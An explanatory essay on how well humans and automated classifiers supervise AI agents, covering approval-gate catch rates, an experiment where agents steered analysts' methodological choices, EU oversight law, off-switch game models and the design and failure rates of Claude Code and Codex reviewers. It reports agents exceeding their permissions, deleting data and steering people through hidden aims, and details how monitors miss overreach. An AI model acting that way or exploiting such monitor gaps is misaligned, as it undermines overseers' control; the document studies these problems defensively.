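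In He and colleagues' experiment, people with more experience of automated assistants trusted the agent more and were slightly worse at telling whether it had done the job correctly (a correlation of −0.20). People who tend to trust technology in general showed a similar pattern. Trusting people may use assistants more, so neither result proves that using assistants makes people careless.

Even skilled developers rely on the agent when it takes them outside what they know. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. The developer said they had reviewed every line and that it all "looked legit". But someone so new to a language can't easily recognize subtly wrong code, so even a line-by-line review gives them little ability to detect it. Other developers ran the same request through two agents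 and felt safer when the answers agreed, although two agents can make the same mistakes.

A company choosing who reviews the storage plan should therefore prefer the person who knows its records over the person who has used the agent most.

### Cases where supervision worked better

Human supervision sometimes works. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied manipulative website designs, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share personal data or a form that makes registration look compulsory. They built 16 mock websites, each with one such design. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, doing the other eight. Participants could pause the recording, let it play if they approved of what the agent was doing, or skip the rest if they disagreed.

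When people supervised the agent, they avoided the manipulation more often in ten of the 16 tasks and less often in two, while avoidance stayed at 100% in the other four. The paper slightly overstates this by saying that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 tasks. Some of the improvements were large. Avoidance rose from 33% to 80% with the pre-ticked box and from 45% to 82% with a confusingly worded question.

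Participants often avoided manipulations they hadn't identified by being cautious. They stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Stopping had no downside for them in the study, but an employee who stops an agent from freeing up storage space at work still has to get that done.

Operator also contributed to these results, since most of the near-perfect scores came from tasks where it needed little correction. In an earlier test without a supervisor, it avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and paused to ask the user in the other five. Supervised participants avoided the manipulation at least 91% of the time in those 11 tasks, but only 25% to 82% of the time in the other five, depending on the task. Those five were hard, and people working alone usually did even worse on them, so supervision still helped.

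Supervising also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of cases when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. One participant later went back to the website and realized they wouldn't have chosen that product. An employee reviewing a list of files for deletion might likewise examine every file without asking whether the company could free the space another way.

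Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a much higher catch rate for per-action prompts than the planted-command study did. Participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went further than they should have. People who received a prompt for each action refused 60% of the 238 overreaching actions and approved the other 96.

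Another group first wrote four rules about what the agent could do, but this didn't protect them better. Salerno and colleagues note that these participants set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to themselves. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them. The higher approval rate doesn't prove that writing rules made people careless, because their rules had already dealt with some of the actions and the rest may have been harder to judge. It does show that an "ask" rule protects people only if they refuse the overreaching actions it sends them.

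### Why the catch rates differ so much

| Study | What people judged | How common the problems were | Problems that people caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Whole plans | 3 of 6 plans | 3% to 27% distrusted |
| Anthropic | Requests during coding work | 1 in a whole session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code | 4 of 6 tasks, 2 of them silent | 39% of silent defects fixed |
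| Yan | Requests in a simulated day | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Tang and colleagues | Recordings of web browsing | Every task | 25% to 100% avoided |

People generally caught more when problems were more common. Someone who sees seven bad requests among 18 soon learns that refusing is part of the job, whereas someone who has approved 50 good ones in a row learns to expect another good one. The participants in the simulated day also only had to supervise, while the testers were trying to get coding work done.

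How visible a problem is seems to matter at least as much as how often problems occur. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because half of the plans in He and colleagues' experiment were flawed and people still missed nearly all of the flaws. Those flaws were hard to see because each plan was neatly organized and covered most of what the user had asked for, whereas a supervisor in the browsing study could watch the agent do something odd.

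Real harmful proposals from a good agent would be rare, like the planted command, and some would also look sensible, like the flawed plans. If rarity and apparent good sense both lower the catch rate, reviewers at work could do worse than the participants in any of these studies. But people at work know their own files and suffer the consequences of a mistake, which no experiment has reproduced. The 13.6% figure is the best estimate for routine requests in long sessions. There is no comparable figure for dangerous steps inside whole plans, because nobody has yet tested a large number of reviewers on plans with such steps planted in them.

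### Whether supervising makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem will grow because "oversight degrades the overseer". They say a person who approves an agent's work all day gets tired and stops reading, and over a longer period loses the skill needed to judge it, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators. They add that users of agents have a harder job than plant operators in one respect, because they have to pursue their own goals and supervise the agent at the same time.

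They also describe a feedback loop between fatigue and training on approval. If tired people approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, training will favour such plans, which will then get even less scrutiny. This can happen without any developer intending it. Salerno and colleagues raise a related concern about software that learns a user's preferences from past decisions, because a run of approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a considered choice.

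Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorize actions, often in the middle of a long sequence, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to settle into good habits. They also doubt that better explanations would solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong and reading them takes the same attention that long sessions use up.

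The evidence for short-term fatigue is fairly good. The interviews fit it, and so does the fall from 17% to 5% over a session, even if that comparison exaggerates the effect. The evidence for long-term loss of skill is much weaker and comes mostly from studies of other uses of AI. One of these experiments measured reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is little evidence of whether they would become worse at reviewing an agent's plans. None of the studies in the table followed the same reviewers for months.

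However, the programmers in the Python study got better at finding silent defects within a single session, after they had seen which of their solutions had failed. Supervision may therefore make people worse at catching errors mainly when they never learn what they missed. This is normal at an approval gate, where a reviewer who wrongly approves a deletion may not learn of the mistake until someone needs the file.

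The feedback loop is a plausible prediction, but nobody has measured it. The catch rates suggest that a developer can learn little from a single click on "approve". Early in a session, about 83% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and after 50 requests about 95% did. In a log of training data, these approvals would look the same as one from someone who had checked the command.

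## When a recommendation is in effect a decision

A catch rate counts only mistakes, but many choices in a plan have no right answer. In the storage job, the company may never have said whether a backup's age runs from the day it was created or the day it was last opened. Both readings are sensible, but they would lead to different files being deleted. If the agent picks one and gives good reasons, the employee will probably agree. The agent has then settled the question without holding the deletion key, even though the employee hasn't missed a mistake.

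### A coin flip behind the advice

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic study from October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured how often this happens. They asked 50 professional analysts to use Claude Code to evaluate an advisory service at a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to offer the service to every farm or end it. The board had set a threshold of about a 3% to 4% rise in productivity but hadn't defined productivity.

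The analysts had to make four decisions to produce an estimate, each with two defensible options. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip that the analysts did not know about determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the strongest honest case for that option without lying, inventing data or hiding unfavourable results. The agent could change its mind if the data clearly contradicted that option.

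| Decision | Options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare, or yield for each unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight farms | Equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | By how they changed over time, or by their levels after statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Those using the service, or all members | 81% |

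Overall, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, about 72 in every 100 decisions depended on the coin. In the other 28, the analyst would have chosen the same option anyway, and the coin matched about 14 of those choices, which brings the total to 86.

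According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a side in 77% of decisions, so it was usually not overcoming a firm opinion. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

But having an opinion first gave only limited protection. In 38 cases, an analyst had stated a preference before the agent made its recommendation. Analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. A Chinese account of the study, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), describes an analyst who spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different choice on two of the decisions, and the analyst accepted its recommendation.

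### From four small choices to the final one

The agent also had a randomly chosen view on the final recommendation, but the direct effect of this view was smaller and uncertain. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending it. The registered analysis estimated the effect at 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069, so if the agent's view had no effect, a result at least this strong would still occur about 7% of the time. The study had only 50 participants, too few to distinguish a moderate effect from none.

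The analysts did not keep control of the decision that mattered. By the time they reached it, their estimate was either above or below the board's threshold, which left little to argue about. Each earlier choice could move that estimate by several percentage points. If one way of measuring productivity gives a rise of 6% and the other gives 2%, whoever chooses the measure has practically chosen the recommendation.

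Herdağdelen and colleagues checked this in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. Knowing only which options the coin had given the agent, they could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% if they had always guessed the more common recommendation. The improvement is noticeable, but an unplanned analysis of so few people can easily overstate it.

An approval gate at the end of such a process would come too late. Even if the board read the report, questioned the analyst and rejected the recommendation, it would still be basing its decision on a number that depended on four choices, each of which could have gone either way.

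### Whose decision the analysts thought it was

After the task, the analysts explained each choice without access to the conversation. In their explanations, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, so poor memory of what they chose can't explain why so few credited the agent.

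The analyst wasn't necessarily deceiving themselves by leaving the agent out. They were asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and a good reason for measuring yield per hectare is equally good whoever thought of it first. But the omission matters to later readers, who can't tell from the explanation whether the analyst worked out the argument or adopted it from the agent.

People also misjudge influences other than AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed the agents as much as the students, but the students admitted it while the agents largely denied it.

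Analysts' confidence was also a poor warning sign. Those who followed the agent on all four decisions rated their confidence in the recommendation at 71 out of 100 on average, compared with 73 for those who departed from it at least once. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), none of experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably changed how far people followed the agent. However, a sample of 50 was only big enough to detect a large difference.

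### How far to trust the 86%

The participants were qualified, but calling all of them experts is a slight overstatement. About 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, and all had passed a test of causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect). But KIberblick notes that nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. They were also new to farming and had no stake in the cooperative, whereas someone who had run its accounts for ten years would probably have had a view on what productivity meant.

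The researchers registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration prevents researchers from looking at the results and then choosing the analysis that makes them most striking. The delay is a real weakness and would matter more for a borderline result, but it hardly threatens the main finding, which is a simple count and very far from 50%. On the final recommendation, the registered analysis gave the less dramatic answer.

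A larger limitation is that the researchers told the agent to take a side. An ordinary agent might set out both options and ask which to choose. But when they ran the agent without assigned views, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. It therefore had strong preferences of its own, though it might have argued for them less persistently.

### Why following the agent isn't an error

Both options were defensible by design, so an analyst who accepted the agent's choice did nothing wrong. When two methods are equally good, it is sensible to take the one a well-informed colleague suggests and spend the time elsewhere. Herdağdelen and colleagues can't tell whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they simply went along with it. Their study compared one set of advice with another, not an agent with a human colleague, and people might follow a confident colleague nearly as often.

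Working with the agent may even have improved the analyses. In a separate group of 11 analysts who worked without AI, six made serious errors of method or coding, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The agent's users were also faster, taking a median of 65 minutes instead of 90. But 新智元 says the 11 had chosen to work without AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The downside of delegation is clearer when answers can be wrong. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports on 20 professionals who used an agent to complete a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, so they finished less of the test.

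Judgement calls are therefore a concern because the same preferences can settle a great many of them, even if no single decision is bad. When human analysts disagree about methods, they produce a range of estimates, which shows readers that the answer depends on the method. If the analysts all use one model and accept its suggestions, their estimates will agree, and the agreement will look like evidence that the answer is right even though it comes from the shared model.

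Giving the agent different opinions to start from may not restore the variety. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) revisited a project in which many research teams had analysed the same data on immigration. The human teams' estimates leaned towards their attitudes. Two coding agents told to hold an anti-immigration belief barely changed their average estimates. This is reassuring about bias, but it suggests that people with different views could still get much the same analysis from the same agent.

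The human accepted the agent's choices with little resistance, which is the important point for alignment. An agent that consistently favoured its maker, or a particular policy, could have a large effect without ever proposing anything a reviewer should refuse. For decisions of this kind, the agent's values would need to be nearly as good without execution authority as with it. Critics of "tool AI" had made that argument about superintelligent planners, but the adviser here was an ordinary commercial product.

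### How far advice can steer people

Research on persuasion gives some idea of how general this influence is. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that conversational AI could out-persuade skilled people with strong incentives. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

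The advantage may be recent, and it varies between models. Chen and colleagues note that earlier research claimed language models were no more persuasive than standard campaign practices. In their own experiments, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

An agent proposing a plan may find it easier to persuade someone than a political campaigner does. The agent argues for a particular choice just when the person has to make one, often on a question they hadn't thought about before, whereas many voters already have a view.

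None of this shows that people would follow an agent towards something bad for them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues that tested this more directly. The 233 participants considered financial or emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a fight with a friend. For each decision, the researchers designed one best option and three worse ones. Some participants consulted a neutral AI adviser, and others consulted one with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option.

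The advisers with a hidden aim raised the odds that people would prefer the worse option roughly five to eight times. The shift was up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called the two kinds of misaligned adviser helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. That drop is far too small to warn people that something is wrong. The scenarios were invented, and people may resist more when their own money is at stake.

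In everyday use, severe cases seem to be rare. Anthropic examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that people were handing over their judgement. About one in 6,000 had severe potential to lead someone to act against their own values. In some of these, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and then regretted it. Claude couldn't send the messages itself, and the users had usually asked it to write them. The analysis left out purely technical conversations, so it can't show how often people at work hand over decisions like those in the farming study.

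### When a score counts as a decision

European law already addresses the argument that a system only advises. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions such as explicit consent come with safeguards, including the right to contest the decision and have a human review it.

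Case C-634/21, which the EU Court of Justice decided in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells that score to lenders. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it made no decisions, because the lender decided whether to grant the loan.

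The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges were also concerned that counting only the lender's refusal would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

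This test depends on what happens to a recommendation, regardless of who formally acts on it. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, SCHUFA's system only offers advice, but the court treated it as a decision-maker because of how others used it. By the same reasoning, a company couldn't turn an agent into a mere adviser by adding an employee who nearly always clicks "approve".

The court didn't specify, however, how much reliance counts as drawing strongly, so it is unclear whether following advice 86% of the time would be enough. The rule also protects individuals only against significant decisions based on their personal data. It would cover an agent that ranks job applicants more readily than one that chooses how to weight farms, and it has little to do with old backups. It mainly determines which safeguards apply and who has to provide them, and doesn't forbid reliance on scores.

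### The EU's rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems, which include those for assessing creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias as something overseers must be able to stay aware of, particularly when the system provides recommendations for human decisions.

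None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

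Naming automation bias in a law is an advance, but making people aware of it is only a modest remedy. In the earlier experiments with two-person crews, training about automation bias reduced one kind of error but not the other. People in the farming study could have known all about the bias and still missed it in themselves, because they had good arguments for every choice. Article 14 goes further for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition. It generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

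The Act also relies on the distinction between advising and deciding when it exempts some systems in sensitive areas from the high-risk category. A system can qualify if it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task. Systems that profile individuals are excluded, so a credit-scoring system can't qualify. The four choices in the farming study would have looked like preparation to most people, but they did much to determine the recommendation. A developer who claims this exemption for an agent should have to show what happens to the final decision when the agent prepares the work differently.

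### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that they rest on a mistake. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule the machine, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

Green objected that people can't reliably do what the policies ask, since they often follow bad advice and override good advice, and that the policies can therefore do harm. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final word. When something goes wrong, that official takes the blame for a system they had little power to correct. Green proposed requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public should then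 be able to review that justification before the agency adopts the system.

The experiments on AI agents support the first objection. The SCHUFA ruling, a year later, partly addresses Green's complaint about rules against solely automated decisions, because it makes those rules harder to avoid by adding a nominal human. It doesn't help when a human seriously considers the advice and then adopts it.

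Other scholars accept much of the evidence but think human oversight can be worth keeping. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that people have several roles in automated systems besides correcting errors. They can slow a process down, take responsibility for it, give reasons to the person affected, or treat that person with dignity. A loan officer who rarely changes the outcome may still help an applicant who wants an explanation. But this argument for oversight works only if the law specifies which role the official has, since someone who is there to explain a decision shouldn't count as a check on its accuracy.

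In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. Laux separates decisions that can't be made without a human from those that a machine makes and a human only corrects, because different measures improve oversight in each case. Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), set out four conditions for an effective overseer: enough power over the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that suit the role.

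The analysts in the farming study had the power to choose and full access to the data, and nothing suggests that they meant to do a poor job. Yet a coin flip determined most of their analysis. Those conditions may be necessary for good oversight, but they don't guarantee independent judgement. Green's demand for evidence is harder to avoid, and the experiment shows how a company could meet it for decisions with no right answer. The company could randomly vary the agent's recommendation among defensible options and count how often the human decision changes with it.

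## What an approval gate is worth and what raises its value

A company can work out whether its approval gate is worth having if it knows how often the agent's plans are harmful, how often its reviewers stop a harmful plan, how much a good plan gains and how much harm a bad one does. Using an agent with a poor reviewer can be better than using it with no gate, but still worse than not using it at all.

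### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled the choice as a game between a robot and a person. The robot wants what is best for the person and has an action in mind, but it doesn't know the action's value to the person, U, which may be negative. It has three options:

- It can act at once, which gives the person U.
- It can switch itself off, which gives the person 0.
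- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which gives U, or switches the robot off, which gives 0.

A person who judges perfectly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting then keeps all the gains and avoids all the losses, so it is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

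This result depends on the person's decision being related to U. If the person decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth, on average, half as much as acting. The robot would then do better to act if the average value of U is positive and to switch itself off if it is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

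Most people fall between these extremes. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over its next best option is:

Δ = σ² · k − |μ| · c

k is the average increase in the person's probability of allowing an action for each extra unit of value, and c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the person's discernment. The second is what the robot would lose if the overruling had nothing to do with U, as when lightning hits the switch. If the robot is certain of U, the first term is zero, so the robot has a reason to avoid any person who might overrule it wrongly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that, when the person is imperfect, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

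Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose.

The robot in this game can bypass the person. An agent can't do that when the gate keeps the credentials out of its reach, so the company makes the same comparison when it decides whether to install the gate. The agent's incentives still matter if it has another route to the action.

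### A worked example

Suppose a plan gains 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 with probability 0.1, and the reviewer never refuses a good plan. If d is the catch rate, the average value of each option is:

```
act without review:   0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20            = −1.1
drop the task:                                         0
review the plan:      0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 × (1 − d)  = 0.9 − 2(1 − d)
```

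The table applies this to several catch rates, including those of the testers and the automated reviewer in Anthropic's test with planted commands. The last column drops the assumption that one plan in ten is harmful and gives the share of harmful plans at which using the agent stops being worthwhile.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Value per plan | Highest tolerable share of harmful plans |
|---|---|---|---|
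| None | 0% | −1.10 | 4.8% |
| Human testers | 13.6% | −0.83 | 5.5% |
| Break-even reviewer | 55% | 0 | 10% |
| Automated reviewer | 89% | 0.68 | 31% |
| Perfect reviewer | 100% | 0.90 | Any share below 100% |

If the gate's catch rate is below 55%, the company would do better to drop the task. Even a weak gate can look like a success, because any catch rate above zero is better than letting the agent act without review. The testers' gate recovers only about a quarter of the loss from letting the agent act alone.

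The last column shows how far a gate can make up for poor alignment. With reviewers like the testers, the planner has to propose harmful plans almost as rarely as one that acts alone, but with the automated reviewer it could propose them more than six times as often. Both catch rates come from single, clearly dangerous commands, so both are probably lower for a harmful step inside a sensible-looking plan.

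Real reviewers also refuse some share f of good plans, which makes the value 0.9(1 − f) − 2(1 − d). A reviewer who catches 89% of harmful plans could refuse about three-quarters of the good ones before the gate's value fell to zero. If a reviewer refuses plans at random, the value is never above zero.

Review also takes time, which matters more as the planner improves. If only one plan in 1,000 is harmful and each harmful plan loses 20, a gate that catches 89% of them prevents an average loss of about 0.018 per plan. The gate isn't worth having if the time spent on each review is worth more than 2% of what a good plan gains. But if a harmful plan loses 20,000, the same gate prevents an average loss of 17.8 per plan. As planners improve, a gate therefore becomes unnecessary for minor mistakes well before it does for severe ones.

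### When the agent and the reviewer know different things

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In one of their examples, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system. The assistant knows only which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

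| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old operating system | +3 | −5 |
| New operating system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person's best policy is to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, which is worth 1 on average. The pair do better if the assistant asks only about new-version code and runs old-version code immediately, since running it can lose only 1. That policy is worth 1.75, so always asking for approval is a mistake here even though the person is perfectly rational.

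If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, the person would approve only the two matching combinations, and asking would be worth 2. The gate is inferior because the person lacks this information. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the whole decision. Partial communication never lowers the best achievable value, but it can make the assistant wait less often.

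Their assistant shares the person's goals, whereas an agent with other goals might choose what to pass on for its own purposes.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a series of decisions. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the person chooses whether to trust or oversee it. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the agent learned to ask near the lava, and the simulated person learned to oversee it there. The simulated person didn't know the agent's goal and corrected the agent by choosing at random among moves that avoided immediate danger, yet the pair completed the task without entering the lava. A reviewer who can recognize danger can be useful without knowing how to do the job.

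Overman and Bayati also prove that, under certain conditions on the two sides' rewards, extra autonomy that benefits the agent can't harm the person. They present these conditions as ones a designer has to build in rather than expect. In their model, the person can't overrule an agent that chooses to act, so safety depends on whether the agent chooses to ask.

### What an automated reviewer checks

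Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model, called a classifier, in place of a person at most per-action prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes the mode at launch. Reading and searching files needed no review, and neither did editing files inside the project, because programmers can usually inspect and reverse those edits. The classifier reviewed everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

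The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision. It removes the results because outsiders may have planted instructions in them. Leaving both in made the classifier worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions. A human reviewer who works from the agent's summary relies largely on the kind of explanation that is kept from the classifier. Without the tool results, though, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a file's name in a listing or invented it.

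The classifier has more than 20 default rules for what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and skipping checks on shared systems. One rule covers mass deletion from cloud storage, so the classifier should stop the storage job unless the employee has clearly asked for those deletions.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the person. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the software ends the session.

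The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about whatever the first flags.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, and the second from only 52 real cases where an agent went too far. If losses are 20 times as large as gains, then at these rates adding the second stage is worthwhile only when fewer than about 4% of actions are harmful, which is probably true of ordinary coding. The second stage looks even better when a blocked agent finds another way to finish, because a false block then causes only a short delay.

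In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is a clear improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably worse for someone who reviews every action carefully.

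### What a second reviewer adds

Anthropic's test with planted commands shows how far the failures of people and the classifier overlap, since both judged the same 1,053 commands.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If people and the classifier failed independently, people would have caught 13.6% of the classifier's 116 misses, or about 16, but they caught six. Allowing for the small sample, the true share is probably between 2% and 11%, still below 13.6%. One likely reason for the shortfall is that some commands look less alarming to any reviewer.

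Together, the two would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. In the worked example, the value of a plan is −0.83 with a person alone, 0.68 with the classifier alone, and 0.69 with both, so adding a person to the classifier may not be worth the person's time.

The combined miss rate of two reviewers is the first one's miss rate multiplied by the share of the first one's misses that the second also misses. A company choosing a second reviewer should therefore ask how well that reviewer catches what the first one misses. For example, an employee with the list of records the company must keep could catch a deletion that looks harmless to a reviewer who sees only the command.

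These figures also assume that neither reviewer knows about the other. A person who knows that software has already checked a command may look at it less carefully.

### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged how harmful each session's actions were and whether the user had explicitly asked for them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

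Users chose their own mode, so this comparison doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories from Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches from auto mode to checking each tool call by hand when working on live systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm simply because more of the work that could cause it happens there.

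Comparing only flagged sessions is also a problem because if the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in one mode, the share of harmful ones in that mode falls, even if the same number of people suffer harm. Session length may bias the result the other way, since Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode and has more chances to do damage. A randomised trial would assign similar jobs to each mode by chance and count the harm in all of them.

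### When the user's permission is ambiguous

The most unfavourable result for auto mode comes from a spring 2026 stress test reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues). The researchers wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact targets or the acceptable risk were not. The tasks were cleaning up code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old build files, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's permission.

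Part of the reason is that the classifier didn't review edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all actions. Among the 160 actions it did review, it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones.

By Machine Heart's count, auto mode blocked 27 of 142 unauthorized actions (19%) and wrongly blocked 22 of 111 authorized ones (20%), so blocking actions at random would have done about as well.

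Ji and colleagues say their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used very different cases. They chose requests where permission was hard to judge, whereas the planted commands were dangerous almost regardless of what the user wanted. Anthropic has since changed the classifier. For example, its input now shows whether a project has unsaved work before a command that could discard it.

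The storage job resembles the stress test more than it resembles the planted commands. "Free some space" does not specify the targets, and the employee sometimes does want a file deleted. Auto mode also missed a larger share of unauthorized actions when the request concerned a single object (94.4%) than when it covered the widest range of targets (77.6%). Deleting one customer database may look less suspicious than a mass deletion.

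### OpenAI's version

OpenAI released a similar reviewer, Auto-review, for its Codex coding agent in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach, and another agent reviews its requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer approach four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

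The reviewer's approval rate is higher than the 97% for people using Claude Code, but it refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which agents exceeded their instructions.

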